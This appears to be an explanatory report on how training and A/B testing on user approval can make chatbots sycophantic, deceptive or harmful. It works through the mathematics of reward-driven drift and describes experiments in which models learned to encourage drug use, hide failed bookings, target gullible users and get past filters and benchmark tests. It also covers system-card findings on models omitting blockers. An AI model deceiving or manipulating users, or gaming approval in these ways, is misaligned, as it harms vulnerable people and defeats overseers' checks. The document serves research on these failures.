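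Many more people have since sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. By 1 December, a case in San Francisco Superior Court was one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The complaints contain allegations, and the families in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) are still finding out whether the law can hold an AI developer responsible.

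### How long detection and repair took

The table counts both times from when the fault reached users, except where it gives another starting point. Detection means the company recognized the problem, even if it didn't yet know the cause.

| Fault | Visible to the user? | Pleasant? | Time to detection | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's hateful replies, July 2025 | Yes, and to everyone else on X | To users who were seeking them | By the next morning | 16 hours, by disabling the bot |
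| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Yes, when extreme or compared with other answers | To many users | About 3 days | About 5 days, by restoring a milder version |
| Claude Code's length limits, April 2026 | Only as weaker code | No | Within 4 days | 4 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026 | Yes, as forgetfulness | No | Over a week to find the cause | 15 days |
| Claude Code's lower default effort, March 2026 | Yes, as weaker answers | The shorter waits were | Complaints came soon after the change | 34 days |
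| Claude's three infrastructure bugs, August 2025 | Yes, but inconsistently | No | About a month | About 5 weeks |
| Codex's small faults, autumn 2025 | Some of them | No | Up to 6 weeks after complaints began | Some fixes still under way on 31 October |
| ChatGPT's goblins, from November 2025 or earlier | Only as a single odd word | Often | Unknown start; several more months to find the cause | Incomplete in April 2026 |
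| ChatGPT's encouragement of delusions, from early 2025 | Often not | Often intensely | First emails in March 2025; full scale unclear for months | About 5 months after the emails, and then only partly |

The two faults that took longest to repair were ones that many users enjoyed. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and the faults differ in other ways. Engineers can change a server setting or an instruction in minutes, but they have to retrain a model to remove a habit it learned in training. Many people found GPT-4o's flattery pleasant, but OpenAI still caught it within days because it was so extreme that screenshots of it spread.

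The table also leaves out faults that nobody has detected and faults that companies found but never disclosed. This makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose a company releases ten faults in a year, and users spot five within a month while the other five go unnoticed. A table compiled at the end of that year would list only the first five, with an average detection time of under a month. If pleasant faults are more likely to go unnoticed, they are also more likely to be missing from the table.

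### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this gap could be dangerous. His essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, is mainly about future AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, but much of the reasoning applies to current chatbots. Its main target is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers in most fields succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and changing it.
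2. They can only fix problems that they can see.
3. Training on human approval rewards answers that look good to the judge. An answer can look good because it is good, or because the judge has overlooked what is wrong with it.
4. People overlook certain kinds of mistake systematically, so training removes the faults they notice and favours the ones they miss.
5. Developers therefore see fewer problems while the remaining ones become harder to see, and a serious failure may come without warning.

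Wentworth compares this to a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop the software from reporting errors, so customers end up with programs that fail silently. This can happen without anyone intending it, because anything that lowers the count is rewarded. The same kind of selection can happen with a model that cannot plan a deception.

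He adds that trial and error can fail even when nothing rewards hiding a problem. The harm may take too long to appear, as with leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people in ways that no short laboratory test could reveal. Or people may not know what to look for, as when OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud. Wentworth also quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's example of a voter called Bob. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and see which ones work. But this trial and error can't help Bob work out whether he should vote for her.

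The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the incidents at Anthropic don't count against the others. Those faults came from servers, settings and instructions, and training had not selected them to escape users' notice. The fact that users found them is therefore weak evidence that users would find faults produced by training on approval. GPT-4o's flattery in April is harder to reconcile with Wentworth's argument, because training on approval probably helped produce it and it was more conspicuous than before. The March version's milder flattery fits his argument better, since it attracted less attention and stayed in use for longer.

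The last step is the weakest, because training on approval fixes some faults and hides others. Whether developers end up worse off depends on how many it fixes and hides, and on what other checks they have. An AI company can look for faults that users don't report by searching conversations for signs of distress, testing for sycophancy and asking clinicians to examine its models. These checks are most useful while the company keeps them separate from training. Wentworth expects companies to train against each problem they find until they can no longer see any, which would leave each new check unable to detect the faults that remain.

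Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, answers the objections in turn. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that has been imperfectly trained to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. He agrees with Wentworth that trying to turn it into a safe superintelligence by repeated improvement would probably fail, but denies that anyone can know this in advance. Watchful staff might notice a sudden jump in ability. Training the model to report its own misbehaviour would make problems less likely to stay hidden. Sceptical experts could examine its ideas in paraphrase, which would make them harder to sway with persuasive writing.

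As a rough guess, Harms puts the chance of escaping disaster at 75% for sudden jumps in ability, 50% for deception and 30% for confusion about the goal. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He also suspects that Wentworth's argument proves too much, since many fields face similar difficulties and still make progress.

In a comment under the essay, a reader, apparently Wentworth, replies that training a model to produce text that sounds like honest self-examination doesn't select for honest self-examination. The commenter adds that other successful fields mostly avoid such difficulties rather than overcome them, for instance through market feedback, which can work if a reasonable share of consumers "are capable of recognizing problems".

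That condition fits the incidents better than trusting or distrusting user feedback in general. Programmers who use Claude Code can run the program it wrote and see whether it works, so their complaints contain information beyond how much they liked the answer. One of the people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had no such way to check when ChatGPT told him he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. A mathematician could have found the mistake, but the recruiter was the one given buttons to rate ChatGPT's answers.

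## Why selecting for approval can change a model: the mathematics

Wentworth's argument assumes that training on approval favours whatever earns approval, including mistakes the judge overlooks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out exactly when such training favours agreement with the user. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper's theorem is about training, but almost the same arithmetic applies when a company only picks the winner of an A/B test, without any training.

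### How training changes the share of agreeing answers

In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says, incorrectly, that they think it can. A model could respond in many ways, each with its own probability. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the mistake. The average of A over the model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, is the probability that the model agrees.

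Let r be an answer's reward. Training aims to raise rewards, but it usually also includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, because a reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The optimization strength, β, sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, so a larger β moves the model further from the original.

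The best possible compromise has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(βr), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers. Adding up the new probabilities of all the agreeing answers gives the average of A × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old probability of agreement, which is the average of A, leaves:

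change in agreement = [average of A × e^(βr) − (average of A) × (average of e^(βr))] / Z

The expression in brackets is the definition of a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers tend to have the larger values of e^(βr). If β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the result becomes easier to read. Writing a for the original probability of agreement:

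change in agreement ≈ β × a × (1 − a) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers)

Whether feedback corrects the model or makes it drift now depends only on the sign of the last term, the gap in mean reward. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, agreeing answers all score 0.5 more than correcting ones, and β is 1. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The new probability of agreement is 0.3 × 1.65 / (0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7), which is about 41%. If correcting answers score 0.5 more instead, the same training reduces agreement from 30% to about 21%.

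Stronger training has a larger effect. With the original gap and β = 4, agreement reaches 76%. Repeated training also raises agreement. If the gap stays at 0.5 and each round starts from the latest model, every round at β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor. Five rounds raise agreement to 84%.

The size of the change also depends on the original model, because a × (1 − a) is almost zero when a model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. In the first example, a model that agrees with a false claim only 1% of the time would end up agreeing 1.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a biased reward does little harm to a model that is very likely to answer correctly whatever the user believes.

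The mean gap can be misleading when training is strong, because e^(βr) gives so much weight to rare answers with very high rewards. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and one in ten scores 3, the mean gap favours agreement, 1 to 0.3. If agreement starts at 30%, training at β = 0.5 raises it to 34%, but training at β = 2 lowers it to 7%, because the few corrections that score 3 receive most of the weight. In the same way, a few flattering answers with very high rewards could increase agreement even when the mean gap favours correction.

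### Where the gap comes from

When a reward model learns from comparisons, the difference between two answers' scores usually corresponds to how often people prefer one to the other. A gap of 0.5 means people choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time, so a modest bias is enough to produce the 11-point rise in the example.

Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the gap may not be positive. It depends on the average logarithm of the odds, so a few answers that almost always lose can outweigh many that win narrowly. Suppose raters choose agreement over a correction 60% of the time for nine-tenths of the agreeing answers, but only 1% of the time for the remaining tenth. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections.

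Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap is positive in practice. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers had the higher mean reward on the rest. Training on human preferences should therefore make a model more truthful on most of these questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

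They then tested the prediction by having another model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on prompts with a positive gap and reduced it on prompts with a negative gap. This is good support for the mechanism, but the 30–40% figure is less secure. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by giving the model different instructions, so some of the gap may reflect higher rewards for an encouraging tone rather than for agreement itself.

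The three reward models were also fairly small. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking, and found that a bias towards sycophancy persists. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation reduced a bias about the length of answers, but this simple repair did not work for sycophancy.

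The gap may also depend on who does the rating. Like John Schulman, Shapira and colleagues suspect it is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to believe a mistake in the prompt. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. The conjecture is untested, but raters do differ. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) report in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that people comparing responses to invalid moral claims favoured the more agreeable one by 23.4 percentage points in one dataset and disfavoured it by 2.3 points in another.

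### Two ways to correct the reward

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with one:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. In the first example, λ is exactly 0.5, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. Where the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training is unchanged. Of all the models that agree no more often than the original, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training.

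The correction doesn't remove sycophancy from before training. It also requires software that can recognize false claims and answers that endorse them, even by omission. Training may then reinforce answers that the software misjudges. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

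Developers more commonly collect fresh feedback on the latest model and retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this process with small models. Over-optimization, in which a model earns high scores without satisfying the raters, tended to shrink with each round. The improvement slowed after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

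That result supports frequent feedback only as a way to correct the reward model's errors in predicting the simulated raters' judgements. The experiment treated those judgements as correct, so new ratings could not reveal the raters' own mistakes. If people do prefer flattering answers, more ratings will measure that preference more precisely but won't correct it.

### Choosing between versions is also optimization

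Biologists have long used a similar formula, the Price equation, for natural selection. In the form given in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), selection changes the average of a trait by the trait's covariance with relative fitness, which is fitness divided by average fitness. Replacing fitness with e^(βr) gives the training result above. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends the equation to learning algorithms generally. The equation also applies to A/B tests, since the versions a company releases survive and the others do not.

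Suppose a company never trains on ratings. For each update, its engineers build five candidates, which differ by chance in quality and in how much they flatter users. Users' approval of a candidate is its quality plus its flattery. Quality and flattery are independent, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. The company releases the candidate with the highest approval.

The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Approval is the sum of quality and flattery, which are independent and vary equally, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of either part. Measured in standard deviations of either part, the winner's approval is therefore about 1.64 above average, with quality and flattery each contributing about 0.82. Selecting on quality alone would have raised quality by 1.16 and left flattery unchanged.

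If the engineers start each update from the previous winner and the new candidates vary as much as before, five updates raise both by about 4.1 standard deviations. Users would be partly right to report that the product keeps improving.

The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions. Each figure is the average change in quality or flattery per update, in standard deviations of that trait.

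| Assumption | Quality | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally variable | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| The same, with random error in the test as large as either | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Flattery varies twice as much as quality, with no error | +0.52 | +1.04 |
| The same, but better candidates tend to flatter less (correlation −0.6) | −0.14 | +1.01 |

Random error is common. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that companies that base launches on noisy estimates sometimes mistake useless changes for improvements, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that a version chosen as the best of many may do worse afterwards. Random error slows drift and improvement equally. The case in the last row is more worrying because every successful test makes the product worse.

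The bell curve is another simplification. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it, and how much less depends on how common extreme cases are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the difference between the measure and the goal follows a bell curve, the correlation between the measure and the goal fades only slowly under stronger selection. If extreme differences are much more common, the correlation can become negative. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that stronger selection can keep raising true quality when errors are independent and extremes are rare enough, but concludes that the KL penalty gives no protection when extremes are common. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case where the error depends on the goal and maximizing the measure minimizes the goal.

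A set of only five candidates rarely includes very extreme cases. Training compares far more answers, so it can exploit a flaw in the measure much more thoroughly.

### What an A/B test can miss

A company could add a measure of harm to its A/B tests and reject any version that increases it. But detecting an increase in a serious but rare harm takes surprisingly many users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. If a new version raised this to 0.10% on a service with 500 million weekly users, the size of ChatGPT in April 2025, 150,000 more people would show such signs each week.

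The usual formula for the number of users needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.0007 and p₂ = 0.001, each group needs about 148,000 users.

By contrast, a company can detect a rise in the share of returning users from 50% to 52% with about 9,800 people in each group. A test of that size would include about seven cases of the harm in one group and ten in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company would have clear evidence that people liked the new version but almost none about whether it was dangerous.

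ChatGPT has enough users for the larger test, although many smaller products do not. Even a test that large can miss harm that grows in small steps. If three successive updates raise the rate from 0.07% to 0.08%, 0.09% and 0.10%, and the company compares each version only with the one before, tests with 148,000 users per group have about a 60% chance of missing all three increases, compared with a 20% chance if a single update raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.10%. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one would help.

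All these figures assume that the company measures the harm perfectly. Nobody can read every conversation, so the company needs software to flag the worrying ones. OpenAI notes that even a highly accurate test for a rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the software caught every real case but also flagged 0.2% of everyone else, the required number would rise to nearly 500,000 per group. OpenAI therefore supplements real-world measurements by testing its models on difficult conversations before release. Adding more users doesn't help detect a harm that the company isn't looking for, as when OpenAI did not look for signs of psychological distress in early 2025.

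### When feedback corrects

The covariance result applies to any fault, not only to agreement. Average feedback pushes against a fault when answers that contain it earn less approval than answers that don't. This generally requires that users can see the fault, dislike it, and feel its effects before they rate the answer.

In the café example, suppose the warmth of the flattering answer adds 0.3 to its average reward, while each user who notices the missing arithmetic scores the answer one point lower. Feedback will correct the model only if more than 30% of users notice. If 20% do, training still favours the flattering answer, even though everyone who saw the problem objected to it. Claude Code's forgetfulness easily meets this condition, because programmers saw it, hated it and suffered from it within the same session. Many of the people whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged could not see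 that anything was wrong, enjoyed the conversations and were harmed later.

Users who would dislike an error may still not check for it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that gains nothing from agreeing with users and only wants its AI to seem as reliable on the user's subject as advertised. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating the AI's answers, because a more reliable AI would give bolder ones. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company does best by moving some answers towards what the user already believes.

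The theory includes no data on real users, but a similar effect could influence ratings. For example, a model might be wrong 30% of the time whether or not it agrees with the user. If people check 60% of its surprising answers but only 10% of its agreeable ones, they will catch errors in 18% of the surprising answers and 3% of the agreeable ones. The ratings will then favour agreement even if nobody enjoys being agreed with.

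*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the timing of feedback. It tested two shopping assistants on 200 people. The first had been trained on a simulated customer's immediate feedback, and the second on feedback the simulated customer gave after seeing a likely outcome of the purchase. Straight after the conversation, participants rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. People regretted their decision 64% of the time with the first and 23% with the second. An A/B test that used only the immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference.

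These conditions are strictest when a company averages its feedback, as it does in training and A/B tests. Far fewer users need to notice a fault for the company to find it. If 2% of users notice the problem with the café answer, the average reward still clearly favours flattery. But 2% of 500 million users is ten million people, and one specific complaint may be enough to expose the problem if somebody at the company reads it and investigates.

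## Training experiments with simulated users and preference data

The covariance result predicts how training on approval will change a model once the rewards are known. To test such predictions, researchers have trained models on approval and measured how the models changed. Few researchers can experiment on millions of real users, so most use stored human preferences or simulated users.

### An early test on Claude 2

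*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) studied the preference model that Anthropic used to train its Claude 2 assistant. This preference model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmfulness.

The team measured three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means praising a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. Answer sycophancy means changing a factual answer to match the user's guess. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake, for example by discussing a John Donne poem as if Sylvia Plath wrote it, even though the model can name the right poet when asked.

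In one experiment, an earlier Claude model wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt and the preference model picked the best. Choosing from more answers reduced both answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy. The team also tested Claude 2 at several points during its reinforcement learning and found that feedback sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy rose.

The same preference model therefore reduced mimicry in one experiment and increased it in the other. The experiments started from different models and used different prompts, so the results don't contradict each other. They fit the later finding by Shapira and colleagues that agreement earns a higher reward on some prompts and a lower one on others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to the behavior.

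Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure is less bad than it sounds, because a bare correction such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me" gives the user no reason to believe it. The model usually favoured corrections that included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging somebody else's mistake.

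### Training on simulated thumbs ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when the approval comes from the users themselves. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated the following cycle:

1. The model talks to simulated users, giving each of them one or two replies.
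2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. The researchers discard the rest.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.
5. The updated model starts new conversations, and the cycle continues until ratings stop rising.

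The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses single answers labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs ratings, which don't compare two answers to the same question. Another model generated about 128,000 different openings for the conversations, so that none was repeated in training and Llama couldn't succeed by memorizing them.

The conversations covered four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What raised the ratings | What the model learned to do |
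|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Support for the plan | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, ask for more details, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something risky | Doing it and having a good experience | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
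| Political questions | Hints at a political view | Strong agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

In a therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called this a great idea. In an advice conversation, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.

Before training, Llama behaved well in almost all settings, although it was fairly sycophantic about politics and sometimes gave bad advice about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only reinforce replies the model happens to produce and doesn't search for new strategies. But a reply that is slightly too sympathetic to the heroin plan can earn a slightly better rating, and the next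 round then starts from a model that writes more such replies.

Williams and colleagues found similar changes in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Llama. They also tried training a model only to imitate the best conversations, which gave similar results but was slower and less reliable.

### How a model can target 2% of users

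In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is especially unrealistic for therapy conversations. Many real people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. The researchers therefore made only some users exploitable, meaning harmful replies could win their approval. They also gave the model a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot's memory feature keeps. The exploitable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users appeared independent.

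Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved well with everybody else. In one example, a restaurant owner asks for help after shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. The model helps him explore the causes of his anger if his profile describes him as willing to do so. If the profile instead describes him as believing the chatbot's advice is infallible, the model blames his staff and family and tells him to yell at them more often.

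Ratings from 98% of users don't protect the other 2%, because a model can learn a separate response for each kind of user. In an invented example, the 2% are exploitable and rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. A model that encourages everyone gets an average rating of 2.14, and a model that is honest with everyone gets 7.94. A model that encourages only the exploitable users gets 8.02, the highest possible average.

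In this example, targeting raises the average rating by only 0.08 points, and 98% of users see no change. An A/B test might show a tiny improvement or none.

In a blog post about the experiments, the researchers suggest that the number of exploitable users matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training data. If they are right, large services are at greater risk than small ones. In April 2025, 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users was half a million people.

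The profiles in the 2% experiment made exploitable users easy to recognize, so the researchers tried less obvious cues. In one version, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with profiles about gullibility. In another, users had no profiles and all began with the same message. The model could tell them apart only by how they responded to its first reply, and it often misidentified them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others, who would never have rewarded harmful behaviour.

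However, half of the users in these follow-up experiments were exploitable. With the invented ratings above, encouragement earns a better rating on average only when the user has at least a 60% chance of being exploitable. If half of all users are exploitable, a cue is enough to reach that threshold when it is 1.5 times as common among them as among other users. If only 2% are exploitable, the cue has to be more than 70 times as common. The researchers showed that a model can target a rare group with a clear cue and a large group with a weak one. They did not test a rare group with a weak cue, which may be closer to a real chatbot's situation.

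### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to continue safety training alongside training on thumbs ratings, using public datasets in which people had compared safer and less safe answers. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect overall, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

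The second was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a longer list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best, and their benefits didn't add up when combined.

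In the booking setting, filtering replaced one deception with another. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But when a user who wanted a film festival pass mentioned a worry about reading subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. It didn't mention that the ticket system had returned an error. A user would discover a false booking confirmation on arriving at the cinema, but a user who decides not to go may never find out that anything went wrong.

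One reason the filters failed was that GPT-4o-mini often didn't recognize subtle manipulation in booking assistance and action advice, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still became harmful. Among the borderline conversations that remained, the more indulgent replies still got better ratings, and the model extrapolated from them to replies far worse than any it had trained on. To prevent this, besides deleting harmful examples, a developer has to ensure that the remaining data doesn't reward replies for being slightly more harmful than others, which is much harder.

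The therapy filter could still have been useful as a warning. The share of conversations it vetoed rose to almost 100% during training, which should make any developer stop and investigate.

### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

The researchers ran their trained models through a standard test of toxic language and two sycophancy tests developed by Sharma and colleagues. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated belief changes the accuracy of the model's factual answers. The second measures how much a user's opinion of a piece of work changes the model's comments on it. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

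| Model | Answer sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

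The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The model trained with safety data clearly beat the original on all three tests, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

These tests consist of quiz questions, requests for comments on poems and arguments, and unfinished sentences. They don't trigger the behaviour because they contain no cues that the user will believe whatever the model says. A reader suggested adding such cues, and one of the researchers replied that the scores would probably become much worse, but that they had not yet tried it. The best place to look for the behaviour is in conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can access.

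Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained on therapy conversations to think through its motives in a private scratchpad before replying. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user. In one test, the researchers told the model in the prompt that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine. The model recommended the drug anyway, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Much more rarely, it wrote openly about exploiting a user. These examples were selected, and the prompt pressed the model unusually hard to explain itself.

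### How realistic the experiments are

One objection is that the researchers built the result into the experiment. They used language models as users and instructed some of them to reward bad advice. The booking tool never worked, and risky actions were always enjoyable. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and companies normally combine user ratings with other reward signals.

Williams and colleagues accept much of this. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, and that only experiments in real products could establish how common it is. Training a model repeatedly on real people in these situations would be expensive and perhaps unethical.

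Their main defence is the 2% result, which means that their simulated users don't have to resemble most people, as long as a small minority give feedback in this way. They think such a minority is likely, because some people enjoy validation, rate an answer before its consequences appear, or can't see what the chatbot did. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback misled real evaluators. Those evaluators should have been harder to exploit than users, since a model generally has no information about the person who will evaluate it.

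This is a good answer to the objection that most people are not so gullible, but it doesn't show that exploitable people rate enough answers to influence training. Users rate very few answers, and nobody knows whether people in distress rate them more or less often than others. It also leaves out the other reward signals, such as the one that OpenAI believes had limited sycophancy. In these experiments, the only comparable checks on Llama were the safety data and filters.

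Larger models could be more or less likely to learn harmful behavior from user ratings. A larger model should be better at recognizing gullible users from weak cues. But if its safety training is so thorough that it never produces a harmful reply, the ratings will have no harmful replies to reinforce.

The booking result is the most convincing of the four because it doesn't depend on gullible users. No user could see that the booking had failed, and even a sensible person would be happier to hear that the table was reserved. The constant errors made it easier for the model to learn to claim success, but tools do fail in real products.

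### Failed actions that users cannot see

AI assistants now carry out long tasks on their own, so users see less of what happens along the way. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of two models, reports that they performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

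OpenAI treats such omissions as a form of deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the models, has a section called "Blocker Deception". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, included tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

As in the booking experiment, a step fails where the user can't see it, and the model gives a more satisfying account than the facts support. But OpenAI did not attribute the omissions to user ratings, and other kinds of training could also produce them. For example, an automated grader that rewards a report for looking complete, without checking the work behind it, would create the same incentive. Whatever the cause, thumbs ratings are unlikely to reveal a missing file that the user never hears about.

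### Tracing sycophancy from preference data to personalization

Williams and colleagues chose what their simulated users would reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta looked for pressure towards agreement in three places where it could enter a real product: human preference data, the instructions given to AI judges, and the personal information an assistant receives about its user.

The researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for a correction or qualification. An AI grader assessed the claim, then classified the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. To test models, the team created SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages written for 953 fictional people. The messages vary in subject, stakes and how open the user seems to disagreement.

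The team began with three public collections of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared answers from different models. In Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four answers. The last column shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

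| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

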